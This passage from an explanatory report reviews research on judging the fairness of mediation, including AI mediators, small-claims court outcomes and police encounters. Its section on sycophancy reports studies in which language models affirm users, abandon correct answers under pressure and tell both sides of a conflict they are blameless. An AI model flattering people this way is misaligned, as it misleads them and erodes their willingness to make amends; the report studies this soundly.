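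Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague also found that telling participants about the bias and asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. An AI mediator could easily ask each party to list these weaknesses before it drafts a proposal, but experiments on flattery suggest that the parties might like the mediator less for it.

### Advice that takes the user's side

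Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user beyond what is warranted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that across 11 language models, the AI affirmed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. They then tested the effects of this affirmation in three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States.

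In one experiment, people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum where users judge who was in the wrong. They always took the place of someone the forum had decided against. They then read an AI reply that either affirmed or criticised this person's behaviour. In another experiment, people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the affirming AI than with the critical one, on scales that run up to 7.

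| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated the quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trusted the AI's moral character | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likely to use the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

These ratings directly fail the discrimination check, because a measure of how good or fair advice is should not depend on whether the advice pleases the reader. The ratings rose when the advice was pleasing, while people became less willing to repair the relationship.

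The failure is clearest for the imagined conflicts, where the affirming reply was wrong by the forum's standard but still received the higher quality rating. The experiment with people's own conflicts is more realistic but harder to judge, because nobody had established who was in the wrong and the critical AI was told to find fault with every user. Some of those users had presumably behaved well and were right to mark it down. A neutral AI would have helped to separate the appeal of flattery from the annoyance of unfair criticism, but the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

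An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reports how many of the 1,604 people in these two experiments described the AI as objective, fair or unbiased in their written comments. The share was 7% with the flattering AI and 8% with the critical one, and the difference was not significant. Nobody had asked them about fairness, so most people didn't mention it, and a direct question might have revealed a larger difference. But the result is a good reason not to rely on comments that praise a mediator as "fair" or "unbiased".

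### How much flattery people reward

In the conversations about people's own conflicts, the affirming AI endorsed users' behaviour about as often as leading commercial systems do. Those conversations could not show whether even more flattery would raise ratings further, or how people would rate an AI instructed to be accurate instead of critical. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested both in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They compared a default language model with three versions of it, instructed respectively to put accuracy first, flatter mildly and flatter strongly. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one version. Separately, they tested how often each version still answered factual questions correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly pressed for a different answer.

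| Version | Right answers under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mild flattery | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strong flattery | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The last two columns show how much higher people rated each version than the accuracy-first one, on 5-point scales. People found the most reliable version the least respectful and least satisfying, and they trusted it less than the default version.

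Extra flattery brought no further gain over the default, perhaps partly because the default model was already quite agreeable. On questions with two possible answers, it chose the one matching the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time. Its average satisfaction score was also 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement.

These results do not show that people prefer false answers, because the accuracy figures come from separate tests and the policy questions had no correct answer. The instruction to put accuracy first may also have made the model blunt. In that case, a low score for respect was accurate, and an equally independent but more tactful mediator might have scored better. Naveed and Fain say that their design cannot separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the model expressed it.

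People seem to dislike flattery once it becomes obvious. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people AI replies to conflicts at work or in private life. The replies ranged from critical to gushing, with neutral and supportive ones in between. Participants' trust in the AI and their ratings of its competence rose as the replies became more supportive, but fell when the praise became excessive. Ratings may therefore offer some protection against crude flattery but still reward moderate flattery.

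Praise can also backfire when a bad result follows. One job applicant in Lau and colleagues' study was surprised to be rejected and complained, "The interviewer told me my answers were good". A mediation participant might feel the same if an AI mediator praised their argument but then left it out of the draft.

### From an adviser to a mediator

In all of these experiments, the AI talks to one person. An AI mediator writes one text that several people read, so it cannot tell a landlord and a tenant that each deserves the whole deposit. If it flatters the landlord's case, the tenant will see this and probably give it a low score. This is a serious reason to expect sycophancy to do less harm in mediation than in private advice.

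But many mediators also talk to each party privately. Naveed and Fain tested how a model might respond in that setting by describing each of 1,591 conflicts twice, once from each side. The default model told both sides that they were not at fault in 25% of the conflicts. The strongly flattering version did so in 63%, and the accuracy-first version in 19%. Some of these verdicts may have been right, since a conflict can arise without anyone being to blame. But that cannot explain the increase from 19% to 63%, because the conflicts were the same.

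An AI mediator that behaved this way could get high ratings from both parties while making each more certain of being right. The AI mediator in Bergen and Kraus's study affirmed students about twice as often as the human mediators did, which makes this plausible.

The shared text can contain flattery too, as long as it doesn't favour anyone. If a statement on speed limits opened with praise for the whole group, none of the five members would have a reason to object.

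Sycophancy would bias a comparison between an AI mediator and a human one if the AI affirms people more, as these studies suggest it often does. It would mostly cancel out between two AI mediators that flatter people equally. To measure the effect, researchers could give every pair in a dispute the same proposed settlement and vary only the private messages before it, sending affirming messages to some pairs and plain ones to others. If the affirming messages raised the settlement's average fairness rating from 5.0 to 5.5, the extra half point would not reflect distributive fairness, because the terms were identical. An AI mediator's 0.4-point lead over a human could then be due entirely to its affirming messages.

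### When people know that an AI wrote the text

Flattery can raise an AI's scores, but knowing that an AI wrote something often lowers them. Cheng and colleagues measured both effects in their remaining experiment, in which 801 people read replies to the imagined conflicts. An AI had written every reply, but the researchers told some readers that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Crediting a reply to a person raised its quality rating by 0.64 points and trust in the writer's moral character by 1.09 points.

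In the same experiment, affirming the reader raised the quality rating by 0.90 points. An affirming reply credited to an AI would therefore score only about a quarter of a point higher than a critical reply credited to a person. A study could find similar ratings for an AI mediator and a human mediator only because the increase from affirmation roughly offsets the decrease from the AI label.

The label did not change how much the replies influenced people. Those who thought the flattering reply came from an AI rated the AI lower, but they became just as convinced that they were in the right.

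Other research has mostly found similar effects. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. It also reports that 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when they believed an AI had made them. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), people in one study preferred AI-written answers, but this preference weakened once they learned the source.

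The penalty does not appear in every experiment. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites one by Li and Yang in which an AI label had no significant effect. *Know Your Author* (2026) also points out that many studies compare different works by humans and AI systems, so a lower score might reflect a worse work rather than the label. If the label itself does lower scores, one possible reason is that people tend to value things more when they seem to have taken longer to make.

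The kind of task also affects fairness ratings. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises a 2018 experiment in which people considered algorithms and human managers about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling work. They considered algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating employees, because they thought algorithms lacked intuition and found being judged by a machine dehumanising. Mediation is probably closer to evaluating employees than to scheduling, because the mediator has to weigh what people have said.

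The main evidence on public deliberation is a German survey of 1,850 people by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*. Respondents were told about tasks in a public discussion that either an AI or humans would carry out. They were less willing to take part if the description involved an AI, and they expected a worse discussion. The negative effect was larger among those who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who thought it benefits society. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, points out that the survey measured expectations, not reactions to anything an AI had produced. Some sceptics might change their minds after reading a good group statement.

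Expectations also affect who takes part, which can raise average scores instead of lowering them. Suppose a town invites 60 people who are comfortable with AI and 40 who are sceptical, and the two groups would rate an AI-drafted statement 5.5 and 4.5 on average. If everyone came, the overall average would be 5.1. If half of the sceptics stayed at home because of the AI, it would rise to 5.25, even though nobody rated the statement more highly. Organisers should therefore tell people about the AI when they invite them, and report how many declined for that reason.

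When people rate representational fairness, it is a mistake to mark a text down because an AI wrote it, since whether a statement includes the lone dissenter's argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. This is less clear for procedural fairness, because somebody could reasonably believe that people in a serious dispute are owed a hearing from another person, and should then take the author's identity into account. Researchers could allow for both by asking people to rate the text before they learn who wrote it, and the process afterwards.

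### Length, fluency and the habit of agreeing

An AI's texts may be longer and smoother than a human mediator's, as in the Habermas Machine study. Readers may take length as a sign of thoroughness and find a fluent statement more balanced just because it is easier to read. Both effects favour the AI over the human mediator. The LinkedIn study similarly warns that material added by an AI can make a post more credible without any extra fact-checking.

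A word limit for both mediators would control for length. Fluency is harder to control for, but researchers could have one editor rewrite all the statements in the same plain style. They would need to check that the editing had not removed anyone's objection.

Survey questions cause a different problem called acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever its content. Wang and colleagues averaged answers to six statements. Five were favourable, such as "the process described is fair", and one was unfavourable, that the process "will make mistakes". Researchers reverse the unfavourable item before averaging. If a person answers every item one point higher than they mean, their score is therefore one point too high on five items and one point too low on the sixth, which makes the average too high by 4/6, or 0.67 of a point. With three favourable and three unfavourable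 statements, the error would be zero.

If the same person rates two mediators, a habit of agreeing with statements raises both scores about equally, so the scores can still be compared. But the habit can seriously inflate a claim that most participants agreed that a process was fair. Organisers could estimate the inflation by asking a random half of participants whether they agree that the process was fair, and the other half whether they agree that it was unfair.

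## Studies of real mediation: satisfaction compared with what people received

In most of these experiments, people rated imaginary disputes or had little at stake. Courts have offered human mediation for decades, and many have asked the parties afterwards how satisfied they were. A few researchers also recorded how much money the parties received or paid, so their studies can show whether people who did worse financially were also less satisfied.

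### Small claims in Albuquerque

In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque, *MetroCourt Project Final Report* (Hermann, LaFree and colleagues, 1993) compared 280 small claims cases that went to mediation with 323 that a judge decided. The researchers classified the parties as minority (mostly Hispanic) or Anglo (non-Hispanic white).

The claims were for up to $5,000, over problems such as unpaid bills, bad repairs and damaged property. Volunteers with at least 40 hours of training mediated in pairs and were told not to give opinions on a settlement or predict what a court would do. Half of the sessions lasted more than 70 minutes. The researchers interviewed the parties by telephone afterward, usually within eight weeks, and reached 88% of those in mediation and 79% of those in court.

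The simplest way to measure a result is to divide the payment by the claim. The report used a formula from Vidmar (1984), in *Small Claims Court*, which leaves out whatever the respondent (the person being sued) already admitted owing:

(payment − amount admitted) / (claim − amount admitted).

Suppose a claimant asks for $1,000, the respondent admits owing $400, and they settle at $700. The simple ratio of settlement to claim is 0.70. Vidmar's ratio is 300/600, or 0.50, because it counts only the $600 in dispute.

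Vidmar's formula can hide unequal treatment if respondents admit less to some people than to others. Suppose a second claimant has an identical $1,000 claim, but the respondent admits nothing and they settle at $500. Vidmar's ratio is again 0.50, although this claimant got $200 less. Respondents in Albuquerque did admit less to minority claimants. *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (LaFree and Rack, 1996) relied mainly on the simple ratio because admissions were closely tied to two differences it examined, between mediation and court and between regular users of the courts and people who rarely sue. The simple ratio and Vidmar's formula gave broadly similar results.

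The table shows their averages in cents per dollar claimed. Claimants want a high figure and respondents want a low one.

| | Claimants in court | Claimants in mediation | Respondents in court | Respondents in mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority women | 65 | 46 | 75 | 65 |
| Minority men | 55 | 40 | 69 | 66 |
| Anglo women | 60 | 69 | 68 | 49 |
| Anglo men | 74 | 71 | 57 | 62 |

With men and women combined, minority claimants got 10 cents less than Anglo claimants in court and 28 cents less in mediation. Minority respondents paid 11 cents more than Anglo respondents in court and 8 cents more in mediation. By this measure, the gap was wider in mediation only for claimants, whereas Hermann and colleagues had used Vidmar's formula and found wider gaps for both claimants and respondents.

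The satisfaction ratings were almost the reverse of the monetary results. Hermann and colleagues found that minority claimants were more likely than other claimants to be satisfied with the mediation process, and that minority women were the most satisfied group. White women, who paid less than anyone else as respondents in mediation, were the least satisfied. The published summary ranks the groups without giving percentages, so the differences in satisfaction may have been small. Still, a court official who saw only the ratings would have no reason to suspect that minority claimants were getting less money.

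### How much the cases themselves explain

Some of the gap arose because the groups brought different kinds of claims. Anglo men more often sought to collect commercial debts, which tend to be easier to prove than a quarrel between neighbours, and more often had a lawyer. LaFree and Rack adjusted for nine such characteristics, including claim size and whether the respondent had filed a counterclaim.

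In court, no significant difference by ethnicity or gender remained after adjustment for case characteristics. In mediation, minority men received 38 cents less per dollar than Anglo men before the adjustment and 20 cents less after it. For minority women, the gap fell from 31 cents to 15 and was no longer statistically significant. Case characteristics therefore explain about half of the gap in mediation.

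Whether the explained half is fair depends on the standard. If fairness means treating similar cases alike, the adjustment is right, because someone with a clear claim for an unpaid invoice should recover a larger share of it than someone with a doubtful claim. But if fairness means people should recover what the law says they are owed, a claimant who got less because they had no lawyer was treated unfairly, and the adjustment removes that unfairness from the figures.

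The ratio also depends on what people ask for. Someone who claims $1,000 for $500 worth of damage and gets $500 has a ratio of only 0.50, despite receiving the right amount. A gap between groups is evidence of unfairness only if their claims were about equally sound, and nobody ruled on the claims that settled in mediation.

The mediators' own ethnicity made a difference as well.

| Mediators | Anglo claimants | Minority claimants | Gap |
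|---|---|---|---|
| Two Anglo | 72 | 37 | 34 |
| One Anglo, one minority | 76 | 41 | 35 |
| Two minority | 61 | 50 | 11 |

LaFree and Rack found no significant gap when both mediators belonged to a minority, but only 27 Anglo and 16 minority claimants had such a pair. Given how much the results varied, the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from 12 cents in favour of minority claimants to 35 cents against them. Their adjusted analysis is more convincing because it found that minority claimants' disadvantage was significantly smaller with two minority mediators. Slightly more than half of that narrowing came from Anglo claimants getting less, so equal results did not mean that everyone did as well as Anglo claimants usually did.

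In the same study, all ten cases in which a minority woman brought a claim before two female mediators ended in agreement, nine during the session and one immediately afterwards. A programme judged by its settlement rate would have counted all ten as successes, but in the six cases that LaFree and Rack could analyse in monetary terms, the women received an average of 6 cents per dollar claimed. Six cases are far too few for a firm conclusion.

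### Why people might be satisfied with less

Perhaps minority claimants wanted something other than money. They accepted non-monetary settlements, such as a repair or the return of belongings, about twice as often as Anglo claimants (26% compared with 13%), and they were more satisfied when they got them. A man who sues his neighbour mainly to get his tools back is right to be satisfied when he gets them, and a researcher who counts only dollars would misjudge his outcome.

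This explains some of the satisfaction but not much of the gap in money, because LaFree and Rack had already excluded cases with substantial non-monetary terms. Minority claimants also dropped their claims nearly three times as often (17% against 6%), and at least two of them got nothing in return. The gap also depended on who mediated, which goals alone would not explain.

Mediators may influence which goals people pursue. In one vandalism case, a Hispanic man had witnesses, and his Anglo neighbours had already confessed to most of the damage. The two Anglo mediators described him as "rigid and authoritarian" and began helping the neighbours work out what they wanted. A claimant in his position might settle for an apology and sincerely say he was satisfied with it.

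Some people may have given high ratings to be polite to the interviewer. A Hispanic woman who owned a jewellery business had sued over a damaged silver belt buckle and accepted a settlement without money. She told the researchers "I was not happy with it" and said she had felt uncomfortable confronting the other party, but she still rated herself "very satisfied" with the outcome. She may have been polite, or relieved that the confrontation was over. If people were generally polite in their ratings, they should have rated judges higher too, so comparing how each group rated mediation and court would help to test this.

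Selection is another possible explanation. The researchers picked cases for mediation at random, but the parties could refuse, and claimants with lawyers refused more often. Parties who reached an agreement were also much more satisfied than those who didn't, so a group that settled more often would look more satisfied whatever it received. The results for Anglo women count against this explanation, because they were the least satisfied even though they reached agreement in 75% of their cases, compared with 60% overall.

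Or minority claimants may have expected less, like the tenant whose earlier landlords had all kept the deposit. To test this, researchers would have to ask people before the mediation what they expect, since assuming the answer would be risky. In *Lay Expectations of the Civil Justice System*, O'Barr and Conley interviewed small-claims plaintiffs as they filed their cases and found that many seriously misunderstood what a civil court could do. Such misunderstandings could make hopes too high as easily as too low.

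The higher satisfaction of minority parties may also be specific to Albuquerque. *The Effects of Mandatory Mediation*, which covers small-claims and common pleas (general trial) courts, reports few differences between white and nonwhite litigants' assessments of court-ordered mediation. But even if both groups in Albuquerque had been equally satisfied, their ratings would not have revealed the 28-cent gap.

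### Fairness without an agreement

Surveys usually find that people consider mediation fairer than a trial. To find out why, Wissler (1995), in *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*, interviewed 281 people from 221 cases in the Boston area, six to twelve weeks after their court date.

| | Process was fair | Satisfied with process | Outcome was fair and satisfying |
|---|---|---|---|
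| Settled in mediation | 77% | 79% | 57% |
| Mediated without agreement, about the mediation | 76% | 60% | – |
| Mediated without agreement, about the later trial | 56% | 56% | 49% |
| Trial only | 62% | 61% | 48% |

People who failed to settle rated their mediation about as fair as people who settled did, but fewer of them were satisfied with it. They seem to have distinguished between a fair process and one that gave them what they wanted. This is good evidence for asking about fairness directly instead of relying on satisfaction. The differences in outcome ratings were not statistically significant.

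Three of the four courts offered mediation only if both sides agreed, so people who like compromise might have chosen it and then praised it. To check for this, Wissler compared about 50 characteristics of people who chose mediation and people who chose a trial, and found no reliable differences. The fourth court required some cases to try mediation, and people there rated it much as volunteers did. People who experienced both procedures rated mediation as fairer, which can't be explained by differences between types of people. However, their trial always came after an attempt to settle had failed.

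Non-response is a bigger worry. About 60% of people who settled in mediation gave an interview. In the trial-only group, 36% did so in two courts and 16% in the two that contacted people by post. If 62% of that 16% considered their trial fair, they make up 10% of everyone the researchers approached there. The true share could in principle be anywhere from 10%, if all the non-respondents thought their trial unfair, to 94%, if they all thought it fair.

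The extremes are very unlikely, and Wissler had some reassuring evidence about non-response. People who agreed by post to be interviewed gave similar ratings to those who had agreed in the courtroom before their trial. Of the people who had a trial after mediation failed, 64% responded, and they rated their trials no higher than the trial-only group did. Non-response probably did not create the whole difference between 77% and 62%, but it makes the exact size of that gap doubtful.

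Wissler also measured what people's ratings depended on. A correlation of 1 means that two things rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| | Rating of the process | Rating of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Award or settlement as a share of the claim | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Outcome compared with what the person expected | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Closer to what the person wanted than to what the other side wanted | 0.53 | 0.83 |

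These results make the low-expectations explanation more plausible, since people judged an outcome much more by what they had expected than by the share of the claim that was paid. Wissler likewise warns that satisfaction may reflect lowered expectations or ignorance of what one is entitled to. Still, people knew fairly well who had won, since their sense of whose wishes had prevailed correlated at 0.66 with whether the payment was above or below half of the claim.

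### Larger lawsuits

Lind, MacCoun and colleagues (1990), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, found a similar pattern in personal injury lawsuits. An earlier report on the project, *Perception of Justice* (1989), describes interviews with 286 litigants in Virginia, Pennsylvania and Maryland whose cases had ended in a trial, an arbitration hearing, a settlement conference with a judge, or a private settlement.

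People's ratings of the procedure's fairness and their satisfaction with the result had little to do with the amount of money, the cost of the case or how long it took. The ratings depended mostly on whether the procedure met their own idea of a fair one and whether the result and costs matched their expectations. For example, people were less satisfied with results from judges' settlement conferences than with private settlements because conference results more often fell short of their expectations.

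A plaintiff with a weak case ought to get little, so a weak link between ratings and money does not mean that the ratings failed to measure fairness, and the same applies to the points in Curhan and colleagues' negotiations. Researchers would need an independent estimate of what each case was worth to show that the ratings missed unfair results. The weak link between ratings and delay is better evidence that the ratings missed unfairness, at least by the standard that people should get a decision within a reasonable time.

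The tort litigants also considered trials and arbitration fairer than private settlements, whereas people in Boston preferred mediation to trial. Wissler's explanation is that lawyers usually negotiated the injury settlements among themselves, while small-claims mediators listened to the parties in person. A later study by the law professor Donna Shestowsky supports this explanation, according to the blog of Resolution Systems Institute, an American organisation that evaluates court mediation. Among litigants who attended their procedure, those in mediation or negotiation rated it fairer than those in trial or arbitration did, but among litigants who did not attend, the ratings were about equal. An online system that drafts a settlement from two short forms may therefore not be rated as highly as mediation that people attend in person.

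### When nearly everyone is satisfied

Many mediation programmes get such high ratings that the ratings are of little use for comparing them. People who already give the top score cannot give a higher one to something better, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Suppose three people rate an ordinary mediator 5, 5 and 4 out of 5. They would rate an excellent mediator 7, 6 and 5 on a longer scale, but on this one they can only answer 5, 5 and 5. The real difference between the average ratings is 1.33 points, but the survey records only 0.33.

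Resolution Systems Institute's *Small Claims* reports that, in Massachusetts district courts, 92% to 100% of parties were satisfied with the fairness of the process, depending on the programme. It reports that 91% of people in small-claims mediation in San Mateo, California, called it a positive experience, although only 48% settled. The organisation also summarises a Dutch study of online divorce mediation, in which people rated procedural fairness 4.27 out of 5 and how the system treated them personally 4.5.

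High scores also leave only small differences between programmes, which take large samples to detect. Researchers would need answers from nearly 600 people in each programme, by the usual standards of statistical power, to distinguish one that 95% of people call fair from one that 98% call fair. They would need about 135 in each to distinguish 65% from 80%. The San Mateo survey, which covered several programmes at once, got back 208 of its 600 questionnaires. If dissatisfied people were less likely to reply, its ratings, already too close together, were also too high.

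Some questions do not have this problem. In the same Massachusetts courts, 70% to 80% of parties were satisfied with the outcome, but only 40% thought that mediation had improved their relationship with the other party. Stakes are usually higher in general civil cases, where Resolution Systems Institute's *General Civil* reports that 72% of parties considered mediation fair but only about half were satisfied with it.

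Asking about particular events can also reveal problems that a general fairness score would miss. More than three quarters of the people in Wissler's study considered their mediation fair, but 11% said the mediator had put considerable pressure on them to accept a settlement.

### An audit of an AI mediator

The MetroCourt study established that a group can be among the most satisfied and still receive less money, so high satisfaction does not prove equal results. Good records are enough to support that finding, but they don't show that mediation caused the lower payments, because the cases that settled may have differed from those that went to court in ways nobody measured. Of the seven small-claims studies in *The Effectiveness of Court Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases* that compared mediation with trial, only one came close to assigning cases at random.

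A court that wanted to introduce an AI mediator could do better by offering it to a random half of willing parties and a human mediator to the rest. It should then compare the two full groups, including those who failed to settle, because leaving them out would reintroduce the selection problem.

MetroCourt is a good model for what an audit of an AI mediator could record. Its archived data, *Metro Court Project* (LaFree and Rack, 2006), combine court records with interviews and follow-up questionnaires. The audit could also record several things that would help separate the rival explanations.

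| What to record | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| What each party expects, before the mediation starts | Whether satisfied people had expected little |
| The claim, the amount admitted, the payment, and how much each party values any other terms | Whether people gave up money for something they wanted more |
| Who declined, who walked out and who ignored the survey | Whether the ratings come mainly from contented people |
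| Every message, including private ones | Whether the AI pressed some people harder than others to give way |

The last of these is much easier with an AI mediator than with a human one. The MetroCourt researchers had to rely on questionnaires and interviews to learn how mediators had behaved, whereas an AI mediator can keep a complete transcript. The parties would have to know about the transcript and agree to it, because confidentiality often helps people speak more freely in mediation.

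Auditors could also test an AI mediator in a way that was impossible in Albuquerque, by giving it the same written statements twice and changing only the claimant's name from one that sounds Anglo to one that sounds Hispanic. Suppose that across 500 cases it proposed an average of $620 for claimants with Anglo-sounding names and $570 for those with Hispanic-sounding names. Because the facts would be identical, the $50 difference would be unfair by the standard of treating similar cases alike, even if the real claimants were satisfied.

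Equal proposals from an AI would not be enough to show that a settlement is fair, because the other party can also treat people unequally. In Albuquerque, respondents made fewer concessions to minority claimants during mediation. An AI that looked for a figure both sides would accept could pass the name test and still propose a lower settlement because the respondent conceded less. Auditors should also check how far each side moved from its opening position, and whether the AI asked for further concessions from the side that had already conceded more.

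Group statements involve no payments, so auditing them would require a different record. The closest equivalent to a dropped claim is probably an objection that a participant raised and the final text left out. Auditors could count these omissions for each group and compare the counts with its members' ratings of the statement.

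## Ratings by outsiders: neutral readers, trained observers and AI judges

To count the objections that a group statement leaves out, someone has to read every participant's opinion alongside the statement. Participants are badly placed to do this because they often cannot see one another's opinions and they care how the statement turns out. A third-party rater gains nothing from a favourable statement, so outcome favourability cannot distort the score. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, give another reason to look beyond participants' satisfaction: people may prefer validation to challenge and agreement to useful disagreement.

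Outsiders also know less about a dispute than the parties do, and they may be biased. A stranger reading the deposit settlement might not know that the tenant wanted a reference, and might have strong opinions about landlords.

### Removing the stake

In 1977 the economist Milton Friedman wrote that fairness is "strictly in the eye of the beholder", since sellers consider a high price fair and buyers a low one. Konow (2009), in *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?*, quotes this remark and argues against it. Buyers and sellers both have money at stake, and Konow asks people who don't. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who in 1759 described moral judgement from the point of view of an impartial spectator.

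*The Moral High Ground* (Konow 2008) used short written scenarios about real policy issues, and varied whether respondents judged as stakeholders or spectators and what information they received. Spectators' views were unbiased, while stakeholders' views were biased. Relevant information reduced the stakeholders' bias until it was no longer statistically significant, and irrelevant information reduced it but didn't remove it. Relevant information also brought people in both roles closer to agreement.

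This seems to conflict with the experiments on the motorcyclist's lawsuit, in which people who already knew their role became more biased as they read the evidence. The kind of information may explain the difference, because each side can find plenty in a case file to support its position, while a few relevant facts about a policy leave less room for selective reading. It may also matter that the people in the lawsuit experiments were about to bargain.

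According to Konow's *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?*, most theories of justice associate impartiality with limited information. Rawls, for example, imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society. Konow's results suggest that giving participants more information, such as one another's opinions before they rate a text, could also make them more impartial.

People with no stake in a dispute still disagree about what is fair. Suppose neutral readers of the motorcyclist's case consider $31,000 a fair settlement on average, but their individual figures typically differ from that by $8,000. A single reader could easily be as far off as one of the parties. The average of 16 readers would typically be within about $2,000 of $31,000 if their errors are independent. If they share an opinion, such as a dislike of motorcyclists, adding readers will not remove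 its effect.

Research on videos of the police shows how such opinions can affect a rating. In *Examining the Links Between Procedural Justice, Bounded Authority, and Legitimacy*, 830 adults evaluated the same staged traffic stop. Those who already considered the police legitimate tended to see the officer's behaviour as fairer. *Framing fairness* (2026) addresses the same problem with footage from officers' body cameras, where viewers interpret the same events differently.

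Neutral readers are probably harder to find for public questions than for private disputes, because most people already have an opinion on speed limits but few have one on who should win an argument over a basketball jersey. Researchers could recruit readers from both sides of a question and report their ratings separately. Agreement between the two sides that a statement left out the cyclists' argument would be much better evidence than an overall average, such as the one from the 155 third-party raters in the Habermas Machine study.

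Spectators' judgements also cannot settle which theory of justice is right. *Which Is the Fairest One of All?* (Konow, 2003) evaluated theories of justice by how accurately they describe the impartial preferences of real people. This is a good test of which theory matches popular judgement, but a theory could match it badly and still be right. Early opponents of slavery, for example, were right even though most people around them accepted slavery.

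### Police encounters scored twice

The most detailed comparison of participants' ratings with outsiders' scores comes from policing. Worden and McLean (2017), in *Mirage of Police Reform*, studied 411 encounters between officers and members of the public in Schenectady, New York. A few weeks after each encounter, the person involved rated in a survey how fairly the police had treated them. Trained observers watched recordings of the encounters and coded what the officers did, for example whether they listened, explained their decisions and treated the person with respect. The observers scored fair and unfair conduct on separate scales, because an officer can be both polite and insulting in the same encounter.

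People's ratings correlated at only 0.14 with the observers' scores for fair conduct, and at −0.31 with the scores for unfair conduct. The two scales together explained no more than 12% of the variation in ratings.

Most of the mismatches were in the officers' favour. When observers gave an officer a low score for fair conduct, half of the people involved still rated the officer's fairness very highly. Only 7% of all cases involved a harsh rating of an officer who had scored well. People under arrest were less generous, and fewer than a quarter of them rated low-scoring officers very highly.

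In two of the recordings, observers and participants judged the same event very differently. In one, an officer shouted "Yo bro, get over here" at a drunk man, handcuffed him, found two daggers on him and put him on his knees. Observers gave the encounter 4.5 points for fair conduct and 5.5 for unfair conduct, but the man rated the police highly. He may have been relieved to hear from the officer that he would get a ticket rather than a night in a cell.

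In the other recording, officers arrested a woman who had fought with her former partner while holding her child. They explained the law patiently, let her change her clothes and told her they considered her the better parent. Observers gave the officers 11 points for fair conduct and none for unfair conduct, but the woman's own rating was clearly unfavourable.

The woman's low rating and the observers' high score could both be accurate, by different standards, though Worden and McLean think her rating missed the officers' good conduct. The observers scored how the officers treated her, not whether they were right to arrest her, and she may have been judging the arrest too. She believed she had acted in self-defence, had shown the officers an ear reddened by her former partner's blow, and was the one who went to the police station.

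### Why the scores differ

Worden and McLean's main explanation is that people see what they expect. Those who trusted the police in general rated their own encounter as fairer, even after the researchers controlled for the observers' scores. The survey measured trust after the encounter, so good treatment may have raised it. But earlier studies that interviewed people before and after contact with the police found that one encounter rarely changes such attitudes much.

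Random measurement error probably explains less. The observers were fairly consistent with one another, with a reliability of at least 0.70, where 1 is perfect. If the survey's reliability was 0.90, the standard correction would divide each correlation by about 0.79, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The 0.14 would become 0.18 and the −0.31 would become −0.39, which are still weak relationships.

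The observers' fairness scales also left out searches, which lowered people's own ratings considerably, though much less if the person had consented. Someone who resents a needless search by a courteous officer is reacting to something relevant that a scale of courtesy does not cover.

Memory is another possible explanation, because people had weeks to forget details and fill the gaps with their general opinion of the police. Terpstra and van Wijck (2021), in *The Influence of Police Treatment and Decision-making on Perceptions of Procedural Justice*, avoided this problem by having moped riders interviewed immediately after traffic checks in two Dutch cities. Observers standing about seven metres away scored the officers' conduct during the checks. Among the 218 riders with both an observer's score and their own rating, there was no evidence that fairer conduct led to higher ratings.

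A ceiling effect, unlike forgetting, might explain that result, since the riders' average rating was 6.29 out of 7 and 59 of them gave the highest possible score. The officers also behaved much alike, which would make a real link even harder to detect. For example, 188 of the 218 encounters fell into the lowest category on the scale for showing care and concern.

Experiments have changed ratings by changing what officers do, with mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, researchers gave officers a script for roadside breath tests that included respectful treatment and a chance for drivers to speak. The script lengthened the average encounter from about 20 seconds to 97, and drivers who received it rated the police as fairer, although only about 13% returned the survey. Terpstra and van Wijck report that an experiment in Turkey also raised ratings, but that in one in Scotland the scripted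 treatment lowered drivers' trust and satisfaction.

Outsiders are better placed to record whether particular events took place, but the people involved know more about how those events harmed them. Outsiders are therefore not necessarily better judges of fairness in general. Observers of an AI mediator could answer narrow questions, such as whether it gave both sides a chance to reply to the final proposal, or whether a statement on speed limits includes the dissenter's point about pollution. The participants could then say how much each omission mattered.

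### A friendly assembly with few reasons

A similar comparison exists for public deliberation. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* evaluates the country's first national citizens' assembly, in which members of the public met over several weekends to write recommendations. Researchers surveyed the members and coded recordings of small-group discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which scores each contribution for features such as giving reasons and showing respect.

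No more than 5% of members in any week reported that they had not felt included or respected. But the coders found that only 6% of demands came with a clearly linked reason, and that a third of contributions showed no respect for the demands under discussion. The researchers also observed that some members said nothing for entire sessions while a few people dominated.

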